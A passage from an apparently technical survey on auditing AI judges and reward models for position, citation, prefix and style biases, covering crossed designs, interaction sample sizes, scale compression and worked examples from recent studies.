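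This comparison doesn't show how often the test gives false alarms. Sabbaghi and Rubin also constructed a four-by-four square where the two expected values are equal, but a test at the 5% level never rejects. In an audit, the treatments are answers and the columns are slots. If the effect of the slot differs between answers, random numbering still gives fair average scores, but the p-value from one square has no guaranteed error rate.

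Fisher and Neyman were also testing different hypotheses. Fisher's was that the treatment makes no difference on any plot of land, and Neyman's was that it makes no difference on average over the field. For answer order, Fisher's hypothesis would be that order affects no verdict, while under Neyman's it could affect individual verdicts as long as the effects cancel out. Testing Neyman's may be enough for someone who only reads a leaderboard, but a developer who uses each verdict as a training reward needs something closer to Fisher's. Sabbaghi and Rubin agree with the statistician David Cox that an average is not very useful when the effect varies a lot, and Cox advised designing the experiment to detect such variation.

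### Asymmetric transfer

Psychologists ran into a related problem when they tested the same people under two conditions in both orders. Counterbalancing assumes that going from A to B has the same aftereffect as going from B to A. In experiments that paired mild heat with noise, a sedating drug or a lost night's sleep, performance in the control condition could depend on which other stress the volunteers faced. The psychologist E. C. Poulton called this asymmetric transfer, and concluded in 1973 that researchers should normally avoid such designs or check them against separate groups.

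Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, calculate the error that carryover causes. The first period gives a fair comparison because no participant has yet seen the other condition. In the second period, the difference between B and A equals the true difference plus the carryover from A to B minus the carryover from B to A. The usual estimate is a weighted average of the differences in the two periods, so with equal weights it is off by half the difference between the two carryovers.

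Suppose a judge scores two answers in one prompt. X deserves 7 and Y deserves 6, but Y loses a point when it follows X, while X loses nothing when it follows Y. X scores 7 and Y scores 5 when X comes first, and they score 7 and 6 when Y comes first. X therefore leads by 2 points in one order and 1 in the other, which gives an estimated preference of 1.5 and an order effect of 0.5. The true gap in merit is 1, so half of the one-point carryover has been counted as preference. The fit shows no error because two unknowns were fitted to two observations.

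Ho and Min point out that a counterbalanced experiment never gives anyone the same condition twice. An auditor can fill in those missing cases by showing the judge two copies of one answer, although the judge may detect that they are identical. Rating answers in separate prompts is closer to Poulton's remedy, but it isn't a neutral standard either. Greenwald (1976) argued in reply to Poulton that presenting a single condition doesn't remove context.

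### Crossing order, cue and quality gap

A crossed design runs every combination of the factors it studies. Suppose an auditor suspects that citations change the effect of order. Each pair has a target answer, and the auditor varies whether the target comes first or second, whether it carries a block of citations, and whether it is as good as its rival or clearly worse. That makes eight versions of each pair. With each factor coded as +½ or −½, the regression is

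logit of P(target wins) = β₀ + β₁·order + β₂·cue + β₃·gap + β₄·order·cue + β₅·order·gap + β₆·cue·gap + β₇·order·cue·gap + uᵢ + vᵢ·order

The terms uᵢ and vᵢ let each pair have its own preference and its own order effect. Without vᵢ, the model would treat many runs of a few peculiar pairs as strong evidence about pairs in general. Here is an invented set of order effects, each the logit when the target is first minus the logit when it is second:

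| | No citations | Citations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Target worse | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The average order effect, β₁, is 0.6. Citations raise the order effect by 1.2 in one row and 0.4 in the other, so the interaction between order and cue, β₄, is their average, 0.8. If "target worse" is coded as +½, β₇ is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, which means citations add less to the order effect when the target is worse.

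Running only four of the eight versions saves money, but it can make the interaction between order and cue indistinguishable from the effect of quality. This happens with one standard half, which keeps "first, no citations, equal", "first, citations, worse", "second, no citations, worse" and "second, citations, equal", even though it balances each factor. Since a judge should prefer the better answer, the results would almost certainly show an interaction, whether or not there was one.

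### Why interactions need so many calls

Let an audit produce N verdicts, half in each order, with a standard deviation of σ. The order effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 verdicts, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the order effect in one group minus the order effect in the other. It uses four averages of N/4 verdicts, so its standard error is

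√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect. Halving a standard error takes four times the data, so if N verdicts are enough to detect the main effect, an interaction of the same size needs 4N. An interaction half that size needs 16N, because the standard error has to halve again. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives this derivation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). For progressively smaller interactions, *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* lists sample sizes of 664, 2,656 and 10,624, each four times the one before.

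The interaction's likely size depends on its shape. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes effects that shrink, vanish or reverse in one group. The first three rows below follow Gelman's examples.

| Order effect in the two groups, in points | Average | Difference | Data needed, compared with finding the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
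| 30 and 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 and 0 | 20 | 40 | the same |
| 30 and −10 | 10 | 40 | a quarter |
| 20 and −20 | 0 | 40 | the average is zero |

The factor of 16 therefore applies when the order effect varies only modestly between kinds of content. If the effect appears with one kind and is absent with another, the interaction is no harder to detect than the average order effect, and if the effect reverses direction, the interaction is easier to detect.

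Detecting a push of 0.20 logits takes about 650 pairs if 30% of them are inconsistent, as estimated in the previous section. Detecting a difference of 0.20 between two equal groups would take about 2,600 pairs, and a difference of 0.10 would take about 10,400 pairs, or 20,800 calls. A full run of SAGE used slightly fewer calls and was inexpensive, so finding enough pairs of the right kind may be harder than paying for the calls.

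An audit only just large enough to detect the main effect is risky to search for interactions. Gelman calculates that a design with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. The interaction estimates that do reach significance are, on average, more than three times the true size.

### Why an exact test is harder

The permutation test in the previous section could exchange verdicts between orders because its null hypothesis was that order has no effect. The null hypothesis of no interaction is weaker, because it allows order to have an effect, as long as the effect is the same everywhere, and it allows some answers to be better than others. Verdicts from different orders are then not interchangeable, and shuffling them would erase the main effect along with the interaction.

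Shuffling the content labels between pairs has a similar flaw. If the auditor assigns citations to pairs at random, shuffling gives an exact test of whether citations change any verdict. But a significant result might partly reflect citations making an answer more attractive in both orders, without changing the push. Sabbaghi and Rubin note more generally that a randomisation test is exact for Fisher's strict hypothesis, while more complicated hypotheses require assumptions.

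An exact test exists for the essays and programs if we assume that every pair has the same push on the logit scale. Each inconsistent pair then has the same chance of favouring the first slot, whatever its quality gap, so the auditor can shuffle the labels "essay" and "program" among the 80 inconsistent pairs. This is Fisher's exact test for a two-by-two table, and it gives a p-value of about 0.0001 for those counts. It also requires independent pairs and forced choices.

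For scores, a common approximation comes from David Freedman and David Lane, who published it in 1983. The analyst fits a model with the main effects only, shuffles what the model fails to explain, adds it back to the fitted scores and re-estimates the interaction each time. Yes/no verdicts don't suit this method, because the leftover part of a verdict depends on its probability. The usual substitute is a simulation:

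1. Fit the model without the interaction to the real verdicts.
2. Use it to simulate new verdicts for the same pairs, orders and repeats.
3. Fit the models with and without the interaction to the simulated verdicts, and record how much the interaction improves the fit.
4. Repeat this 999 times, and count how often the improvement is at least as large as in the real data.

The reliability of both methods depends on the model in the first step. If that model leaves out the variation between pairs, both methods will produce too many false alarms.

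### Citations and order in TraceJudgeBench

TraceJudgeBench tests whether citations sway AI judges. Its basic pairs, described in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), contain the same answer twice, once plain and once with source titles, citation markers or similar additions. One question asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The correct verdict is a tie because both versions say yes and give the same evidence, which one of them repeats in a citation block.

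Citations swayed all three commercial judges, and order also affected how often the cited version won. Zhao and colleagues showed two of the judges identical plain answers to check whether the order effect was a general position effect.

| Judge | Ties on identical plain answers | Cited version wins | Gap in those wins between orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 85.8% | 2.7 points |
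| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,200 of 1,200 | 50.9% | larger, no figure given |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 400 of 400 | 47.2% | larger, no figure given |

Zhao and colleagues found no order effect until one answer carried citations, and they conclude that the effect depends on citations. An interaction like this, where the order effect vanishes in one group, would be the easiest kind to detect. But the answers without citations were also identical, so the comparison can't separate the effect of citations from that of different wording. A judge can tie on identical text yet favour one slot when the wording differs, as Llama-3.1-8B did in the previous section.

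A constant push could also produce these results, because the judges were allowed to call ties. For example, a judge might pick a winner only when its preference is stronger than 1 unit, and have a constant push of 0.3 toward the first slot. Two identical answers give a preference of 0.3, so the judge always calls a tie. If citations add 0.9, the preference for the cited version is 1.2 when it comes first, so it wins, but 0.6 when it comes second, so the judge calls a tie. The order gap then appears only with citations, even though the push is the same. This explanation also fits the largest gaps, which came from the two judges that picked the cited version about half the time, where many pairs would be near the threshold.

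TraceJudgeBench lacks a control set of plain answers that differ in wording but not in quality. Its six variations on the citations partly make up for this. For GPT-5.5, versions with full citations won 74.5% of comparisons, those with only source titles won 58.8%, and those with meaningless padding lost 99.5%. Zhao and colleagues have released the raw verdicts, so others could compute the order gap for each variation and check whether it depends on the citations specifically or appears with any visible difference.

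The benchmark also varies the quality gap. In 100 "moderate" pairs, both versions reach the right final answer, but the cited one leaves out a step in the evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the plain version in 91 pairs. Under an ordinary prompt, the three judges chose the plain version at least 99.5% of the time. Instructing them to put correctness first and ignore citation style cut this rate to 71.5% for Claude and 79.0% for DeepSeek, and nearly all the other verdicts became ties. The strictest prompt, which required a tie when the final answers matched, cut GPT-5.5's rate to 2.0%.

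A judge that calls everything a tie shows no order effect and no interaction, so an audit should always report the share of ties alongside a small order gap. Zhao and colleagues recovered 97–100% of the correct choices by having the judge rewrite both answers in a fixed format without citations, then compare the rewritten versions. This method cost over five times as much as a single call. The rewriting step also records missing evidence, so it may do part of the judging.

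In these moderate pairs the cited version is always the worse one, so the citation cue is aliased with the quality gap. A judge that disliked citations would pick the same answers as a judge that recognized quality. A fully crossed version would include an equal number of pairs in which the cited answer has the more complete evidence.

### Order as a covariate

Many studies model order only to remove it. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, studied which of two web pages a language model cites first in its answer. They tested 18 differences between pages, such as a missing price or an old date, on six models in 252,000 trials. Each scenario ran in both orders, five times per order and question wording, except in the test of order itself. For each difference and model they fitted

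logit of P(A cited first) = β₀ + β₁X + uₛ + vₛₒ

where X is +½ if page A comes first and −½ if it comes second, uₛ is a random amount for the scenario, and vₛₒ is a random amount for each scenario in each order.

They report no interaction between order and content, but their design could have measured two. The first is captured by vₛₒ. If a scenario's two values differ, order affects that scenario more or less than average, so the variance of vₛₒ measures how much the order effect varies between scenarios. For the second, comparing β₁ across the content differences would show whether order matters more when the pages differ in, say, formatting than in price. Anyone who repeats each pair in both orders already has the data for the first check.

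When the two pages differed only in position, the odds that a model cited the first page first were at least 1,795 to 1. These models had to cite one source first, whereas TraceJudgeBench's judges could declare a tie and did so on every pair of identical answers. Tests with identical content can therefore suggest no position effect or a very large one, depending on whether the format allows a tie.

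### Preference instability in lists

An auditor can use the many pairs in a list to test whether the judge's preference between two items depends on the positions of both. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three small open models rank films and books for users, with each list shown in 20 random orders. They divided each list into broad regions such as head, middle and tail. For each pair of items, they calculated how often one ranked above the other for each combination of regions the two appeared in. Pairwise preference instability is the highest of these shares minus the lowest, averaged over all pairs.

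For lists of 25 items, the plain models scored between 0.39 and 0.54. A correction method called STELLA scored between 0.83 and 0.89, the worst of the four methods. Yet in the lists where Bito and colleagues checked, STELLA evened out how often items from each position reached the top five, so it would have passed an audit that measured only average exposure.

But the measure doesn't isolate an interaction. A fixed bonus for early positions can reverse the ranking of two close items whenever they swap places, which gives that pair the maximum score of 1 without any interaction. Noise also inflates the measure. A pair can occupy nine combinations of the three regions, so 20 orders supply only about two rankings for each combination. A method that ordered every pair by coin toss would score above 0.9, close to STELLA's result. STELLA's rankings also hardly agreed from one order to the next,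 so it may have found good items for the top and left the rest in nearly random order. To find an interaction, the analyst should first fit a constant effect for each position and then test whether the remaining differences exceed the noise.

### Putting a limit on an interaction

A result of "no significant interaction" means little unless the audit could have detected one. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether five models treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently according to names that suggest race and gender. In an earlier benchmark of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them together. That reversal would be an interaction between group and format. The new audit made 40,726 requests and used Graeco-Latin squares to balance race, quality and position in many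 of the rankings.

The main interaction, for applicants with Black names in hiring, was +0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17. The estimate is almost zero, but Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the interval could still contain a reversal as large as the published one. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about ten times as much data.

Equivalence tests gave tighter limits on the separate effects of race within each format. An equivalence test checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside a margin chosen beforehand, which for hiring rankings was 0.067 rank positions. The first 150 sets of applications were too few, and adding 600 more lowered the limit to 0.052. An auditor can use the same test to show that an order effect is nearly constant, but needs a larger sample because an interaction has a larger standard error.

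Vohra and Ravikiran also planted racial differences of known size in the patient rankings. They estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but couldn't distinguish planted differences of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. An audit of order could do the same by adding a shift of known size to the verdicts on one group of pairs.

One of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks initially produced a false interaction. Under one rewording of the instructions, applicants with Black names scored 0.42 points lower on average than those with White names. But the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the applications with White names. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the apparent effect of wording almost vanished. The same error can occur in an audit of order if the pairs with citations come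 from harder questions than the pairs without them. The crossed design therefore adds and removes citations within the same pair.

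## When does the scoring scale create a false interaction?

A scoring scale can create a false interaction when it compresses differences near its ends. If a judge has the same underlying bias toward the first slot on every pair, it will look less biased on clear-cut pairs when the auditor measures the bias in percentage points. Similarly, a rating from 1 to 5 leaves the best answers little room to gain. This compression could explain any interaction except one that reverses the direction of an effect. The common finding that position bias shrinks as the quality gap grows involves no reversal, so the scale alone could explain it.

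### One push on three scales

As noted in the first section, a constant push of 1 logit lifts a win rate of 50% to 73.1%, but one of 95.3% only to 98.2%. Whether order seems to interact with quality depends on the unit:

| Measure of the change | Even pair | Clear-cut pair | Order seems to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 23.1 | 2.9 | less on clear-cut pairs |
| Logits gained | 1 | 1 | equally |
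| Share of losses avoided | 46% | 62% | more on clear-cut pairs |

All three rows come from the same four win rates. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a response probability matters only for what it reflects about some underlying quantity. Conclusions about interactions therefore need a stated rule that connects the probability to that quantity. For an AI judge, the underlying quantity is the strength of its preference, and the usual rule is the logistic curve.

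### Does position bias really shrink on clear-cut pairs?

The study of 15 judges described earlier found that verdicts were most consistent where one answer was clearly better. A constant push produces the same pattern. In the next table, the push b is 1 logit, and the judge runs once in each order on 1,000 pairs at each quality gap. The win rates are for the better answer.

| Quality gap, in logits | Win rate when first | Win rate when second | Difference, in points | Pairs with first slot both times | Pairs with second slot both times |
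|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 | 534 | 72 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 38.1 | 440 | 60 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 22.2 | 256 | 35 |
| 3 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10.1 | 117 | 16 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the number of inconsistent pairs falls by more than three quarters. But the ratio of first-slot to second-slot pairs stays at about 7.4 to 1, because it depends only on b. If the push really weakened as the gap grew, the ratio would move toward 1 to 1.

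Ordinary swap data can therefore separate a weaker push from compression, as long as the auditor sorts the pairs by quality gap and records which slot the judge picked in each inconsistent pair. The gap has to be measured independently of the judge, for example by human ratings or answers of known correctness. The judge's verdicts also need some randomness. If the push were constant, a judge that always returned its likelier verdict would pick the first slot both times on every pair whose gap was smaller than the push, and would be consistent on every pair with a larger gap. The ratio would be infinite for the smaller gaps and undefined for the larger ones, so it couldn't measure the push at any gap.

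With repeated runs or the judge's internal probabilities, the auditor can fit a crossed model of the kind described in the previous section:

logit of P(better answer wins) = β₀ + β₁·order + β₂·gap + β₃·order·gap

Order is +1 when the better answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. A constant push gives β₃ = 0, and a push that weakens as the gap between the answers grows gives a negative β₃. The outcome must be whether the better answer wins. If the analyst names the answers A and B arbitrarily, the preference for A is positive on some pairs and negative on others, and multiplying it by order no longer tests whether the push depends on the size of the gap.

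The analyst also has to fit the model to individual pairs. Suppose b is 1 for every pair, and a group contains equal numbers of pairs with gaps of 0 and 4. The better answer's average win rate is 86.2% when first and 61.1% when second. Converting those averages to logits gives a push of 0.69 instead of 1, so a group with mixed gaps would appear less biased than a group with similar gaps.

Some recent models of AI judges assume that a bias shifts the log-odds by the same amount however strong the preference is, so they can't test that assumption. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a shift for each presentation condition and lets it vary between judges, but not with the strength of the preference. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), Katoch, Selby and colleagues likewise model position as a fixed amount added to the log-odds.

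Liu and colleagues assembled data that would suit the test. They found 7,114 cases in which the same judge had seen the same two answers to a question in both orders, with 22,816 judgments in all. About three judgments per case is too few to estimate a push for each pair, but enough to compare large groups. The comparison would need an independent measure of quality and the ratio of counts. Liu and colleagues summarize these cases in probabilities, which even a constant push would change less on clear-cut pairs.

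### Ratings that reach the end of the scale

A bounded rating scale can compress score differences abruptly at its limits. Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 5, and placing any answer first raises its underlying score by exactly one point. The software records any score above 5 as a 5.

| Answer | Impression when second | Impression when first | Recorded gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
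| Excellent | 4.6 | 5.6 | 0.4 |

The difference between the two gains is −0.6 points, so the judge seems less biased when scoring excellent answers, even though its bias is the same for both kinds of answer. A ceiling can also hide a real interaction. If the first slot added two points to the judge's impression of excellent answers, their recorded gain would still be 0.4.

An average well below 5 doesn't rule out a ceiling effect. Suppose three runs on one answer give impressions of 3.4, 4.4 and 5.4. The scale records the last as 5, so the recorded average is 4.27, which is 0.73 points below the limit. Adding a point to each impression raises the recorded average by only 0.53, to 4.80, because two of the three ratings are now capped at 5. An audit should therefore report the share of ratings at each limit as well as the averages.

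*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage users' one-sided attachment to them, found a related problem at the bottom of the scale when it compared treatment and control scores under two judges. Judge B rarely gave a zero, so its control scores averaged 1.207, against 0.289 for judge A. Eight of 24 effects were negative under judge B and one under judge A. The reversals included all the matched effects for the two Claude models, which had the lowest control scores. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically (correlation 0.98).

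*CoMPASS* calls this a floor effect, which explains why effects shrank more easily than it explains why some became negative. If treatment raised all scores, merging the lowest ones would push the difference toward zero but not past it. The judges probably also disagreed about which replies deserved higher scores, and *CoMPASS* suggests that judge B may have applied one clause of the instructions too widely.

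### Which interactions survive any change of scale?

Statisticians call an interaction removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it disappear. Such a change can stretch or squeeze parts of the scale, but a higher value always stays higher. Here are two invented sets of win rates:

| | Second | First | Order effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, no citations | 50% | 70% | 20 |
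| Example 1, citations | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| Example 2, no citations | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| Example 2, citations | 55% | 65% | 10 |

In example 1, citations appear to halve the order effect, but in logits the two order effects are 0.85 and 0.81, so the interaction almost vanishes. In example 2, no scale can remove the interaction, because citations help an answer in the second slot (its win rate rises from 50% to 55%) and hurt it in the first (70% to 65%). If the effects of order and citations were additive on some scale, citations would help in both slots or hurt in both.

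The order effect favours the first slot in all four rows, so an auditor who looked only at the last column would miss the reversal. The auditor has to check both the effect of order at each level of content and the effect of content in each order.

Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, give a rule for two-by-two tables: the smallest of the three effects (the two main effects and the interaction) is always uninterpretable. If the order effects in the two rows are e₁ and e₂, the main effect of order is (e₁ + e₂)/2 and the interaction, scaled the same way, is (e₁ − e₂)/2. Ignoring signs, the interaction is larger than the main effect exactly when e₁ and e₂ point in opposite directions. The same holds for the columns. In example 1 the interaction is 5 points and the main effects are 15 for order and 25 for citations, so the interaction is removable.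 In example 2 the interaction is again 5, but the main effect of citations is zero, so the interaction is not removable.

By this standard, the judge in the earlier example, which favoured the first slot on essays and the second on programs, shows a real interaction on any scale. If a position bias only shrinks with the quality gap, rescaling the scores can remove the interaction. The reversal must also be larger than chance would explain, so an order effect of 20 points in one group and −2 in the other is weak evidence of a reversal if the −2 could easily be +2.

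Average ratings need more care than win rates. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (Yamauchi, 2020) points out that the difference between two ordinal outcomes is not well defined, because the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. Changing the spacing can even change which of two averages is higher. For example, two ratings of 3 have a higher average than a 1 and a 4, but not if a 4 is worth twice as much as a 3. An auditor can check a reversal by comparing the share of ratings at or above each level. If the reversal appears at every level, no respacing can remove it.

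### What do the remedies assume?

| Remedy | Main assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit model of verdicts | Effects add in log-odds | Some pairs always get the same verdict |
| Ordinal model of ratings | Order shifts the impression, not the cut-offs between ratings | Nearly all ratings are the same |
| Censored regression | A rating at the limit stands for a higher hidden value | The top rating means "fully correct" |
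| Items away from the limits | The judge treats middling items like extreme ones | The audit is about excellent answers |
| Reporting on two scales | None about the judge | The scales disagree |

A logit model is the usual choice for yes/no outcomes. In *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, Lee and Lee (2025) recommend one for differences between differences. The model removes the compression only if the judge's preferences follow the logistic curve.

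Ordinal models extend this idea to ratings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a many-facet Rasch model, a tool from educational testing, to ratings of summaries by people and by language models:

log of P(rating c + 1) / P(rating c) = quality − severity of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − τ꜀

The model estimates a cut-off τ꜀ for each step, so the steps can differ in size. An auditor can add terms for order and for the order-by-content interaction. A constant order effect then raises an average answer's expected rating more than an excellent one's without showing up in the interaction term.

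This version assumes that all raters respond equally strongly to quality. *AGORA* (2026) relaxes this assumption with a graded-response model, in which the chance of a rating of k or more is the logistic function of αθ − βₖ, where θ is the item's quality, α is the judge's sensitivity and βₖ are the judge's cut-offs. A five-point scale takes five parameters per judge, compared with 25 for a full table of confusions between ratings.

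Software can fit such a model smoothly even when its scale doesn't measure quality. Guerra and colleagues checked theirs with answers known to be right or wrong. On a scale of 1 to 5, judges without the answer key gave right answers 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32 on average. With the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The wider gap makes the scores given with the key better for fixing the ends of the scale, but answers that score this close to 1 and 5 would be a poor choice for testing an interaction.

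Censored regression, or the Tobit model, treats a rating at the limit of the scale as a hidden value that could lie beyond it. It usually also assumes that the hidden values follow a bell curve with constant spread. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how personalised AI-written scenarios affect people's attitudes, used it to check for ceiling effects. In one experiment, 27.4% of the control group and 27.6% of the treated group gave the top rating on the item most at risk, and the Tobit and ordinary estimates were identical. In another, treatment raised the share of top ratings by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. Comparing the groups' shares of ratings at the limit is a useful first check. But if a judge is told to give 5 to any fully correct answer, there may be no hidden value above 5 to estimate.

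Choosing different items avoids the need for a hidden scale. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that judges' ratings bunched together on gold-standard translations and summaries. Every judge tested gave lower and more spread-out ratings on real system outputs, so the bunching came from the material rather than from the judges' inability to tell answers apart.

Reporting results on several scales shows which conclusions depend on the scale. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) compared an accuracy gap between 17% and 62% on easy benchmark items with one between 57% and 66% on real data. The benchmark gap was larger in percentage points, log-odds and share of errors removed, but the proportion of it that was absent on real data was 78.5%, 80.3% and 60.0% respectively.

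### When the raw score is the right scale

If software acts on the raw score, a raw-scale interaction has real consequences even when the judge's underlying bias is constant. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, which added a low earlier score to the prompt, a text passed if it scored at least 4 out of 5. Which judge seems most affected depends on the measure:

| Judge | Change in average score | Change divided by the spread of scores | Change in acceptance, in points |
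|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |

Llama-3.2-3B has the largest change relative to its spread but the smallest change in acceptance. Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell slightly less than Llama's, but its acceptance rate fell almost three times as far. Acceptance depends on how many scores cross the pass mark, which can't be determined from the average and spread. A developer who uses the judge to decide what passes should compare acceptance rates, and a hidden scale would obscure the result.

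The same applies to training when the raw rating serves as the reward. The excellent answer in the earlier example really does gain only 0.4 points from the first slot, while the average answer gains a full point. With the average answer first and the excellent one second, their rewards are 4.0 and 4.6. In the opposite order they are 3.0 and 5.0, so the model in training gets a much stronger signal to prefer the better answer, even though the judge's bias toward the first slot is equally strong in both cases.

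## How can a reward model that sees one answer at a time be audited?

A scalar reward model that scores each answer separately can't have an order effect, but its scores can still depend on how each answer is presented. An auditor can measure this by editing answers so that good and bad content both appear in every style. Averaging over these edits can hide a style effect that reverses individual rankings, and the edits may change more than the style.

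### What remains without a rival answer

A scalar reward model gives answer X the score r(X) whether it scores answer Y earlier, later or not at all. The difference r(X) − r(Y) is therefore the same in both orders, so swapping the answers can't reveal an order effect. (Generative reward models that read both answers at once do have order effects, as the second section showed.) The score can still depend on the text itself, including its opening phrase, formatting, length and the order of its parts.

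Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found order effects of this last kind in all five scalar reward models they tested. Their prompts listed four possible answers in a sentence, and the reward model scored each one in a separate pass. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points on school mathematics depending on whether the prompt listed the correct option first or last, but by only 1.8 points on MMLU. The options had no letter labels, so this was a position effect, not a label effect. The Latin squares described earlier can be used here unchanged.

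Crossed designs need unusually few model calls when the reward model is scalar. Suppose an auditor writes k good versions of an answer and k bad ones. Scoring each version once takes 2k calls and is enough to compare every good version with every bad one, which makes k² comparisons. A pairwise judge would need 2k² calls to run each comparison in both orders. A scalar model also doesn't sample its output, so repeated runs differ very little.

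### Putting each prefix on both answers

The simplest edit adds a sentence to the start of an answer. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added "I am a woman.", "I am a man." or one of three similar sentences about race, with an empty prefix as a control. They trained reward models from seven language models, ranging from OPT-350M to Llama 2 13B, on preferences from Reddit forums and on a dataset from Anthropic.

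Their models aren't strictly scalar, because the input contained both answers. The model scored the pair in each order, and the higher score decided the winner. But the design applies directly to models that read one answer at a time.

Kumar and colleagues used two measures. Auto-influence compares two copies of the same answer with different prefixes, and is the distance of the win rate from 50%. Cross-influence puts one prefix on the answer people preferred and another on the answer they rejected, and is the change in accuracy. Here are the results for Llama 2 7B on a legal advice forum:

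| "I am a woman." added to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| neither answer | 79.1% |
| the preferred answer | 88.0% |
| the rejected answer | 61.1% |
| both answers | 79.0% |

The table shows why each prefix has to be tested separately on the preferred answer and on the rejected answer. Adding it only to preferred answers would suggest that it helps the model, adding it only to rejected answers would suggest that it harms the model, and adding it to both at once would suggest that it has no effect.

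Suppose a scalar model scores the preferred answer m points above the rejected one when neither has the prefix, and the prefix adds a to the preferred answer's score and c to the rejected answer's. The preferred answer's lead is then m + a if only it has the prefix, m − c if only the rejected answer does, and m + a − c if both do. The auditor can calculate the average bonus, (a + c)/2, and the interaction, a − c, by scoring each answer with and without the prefix, four scores in all.

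The gain of 9 points and the loss of 18 don't prove an interaction, because the changes are closer in size when measured in logits, at +0.66 and −0.88.

When the two answers were identical, the version with "I am a woman." beat the version without a prefix 98.8% of the time. Even a tiny bonus will decide nearly every comparison between identical texts, so this figure can't be compared directly with a change of 9 or 18 points in accuracy. Auto-influence shows whether a preference exists and how consistent it is, but reveals little about its size. For a scalar model, the auditor should also report the bonus relative to the typical difference in score between two real answers.

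The empty prefix is also a weak control. On the Reddit data, every added sentence beat the empty prefix, perhaps because personal statements are common in popular comments. Comparing "woman" with "man" is a better test of the effect of gender, and "woman" won 90.5% of those comparisons. A neutral sentence of the same length would have been another useful control.

The training data seems to have caused most of the bias. Kumar and colleagues compared all but the smallest of the seven language models before and after training. These six models preferred different prefixes at first, but agreed closely after training on the Reddit data. Adding three copies of each training pair with random prefixes greatly reduced the prefixes' effect on accuracy. Training with the racial prefixes also reduced the effect of the gender prefixes, though by less.

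Fein and colleagues ran a similar test on true scalar models, using an opening that expressed doubt ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…"). Adding it to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. On school mathematics, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the direct version higher than the doubtful one almost every time, including when the answer was wrong and doubt was justified.

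### Crossing correctness with style

A prefix is either present or absent, but other features can have more than two levels. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) crosses correctness with three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown (headings, bold type and lists). Its 1,327 prompts cover chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the right and wrong answers, then removed the Markdown to make the plain-text versions and summarised those to make the concise ones.

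Each prompt gives six scores and nine comparisons:

| | Wrong answer, concise | Wrong answer, detailed | Wrong answer, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right answer, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right answer, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The diagonal compares answers in the same style, so it measures how well the model identifies the better content. In the bottom left corner, the right answer has the most elaborate style and the wrong one the plainest, which helps a model that favours elaborate answers. The top right corner swaps the styles, which puts the same model at a disadvantage. A model that scored answers only on style and favoured elaborate ones would get 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

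The diagonal isn't perfectly matched for length. In the chat section, detailed right answers average 351 tokens and detailed wrong ones 406, so a model that rewards length is at a disadvantage even on the diagonal. In mathematics the lengths are almost equal.

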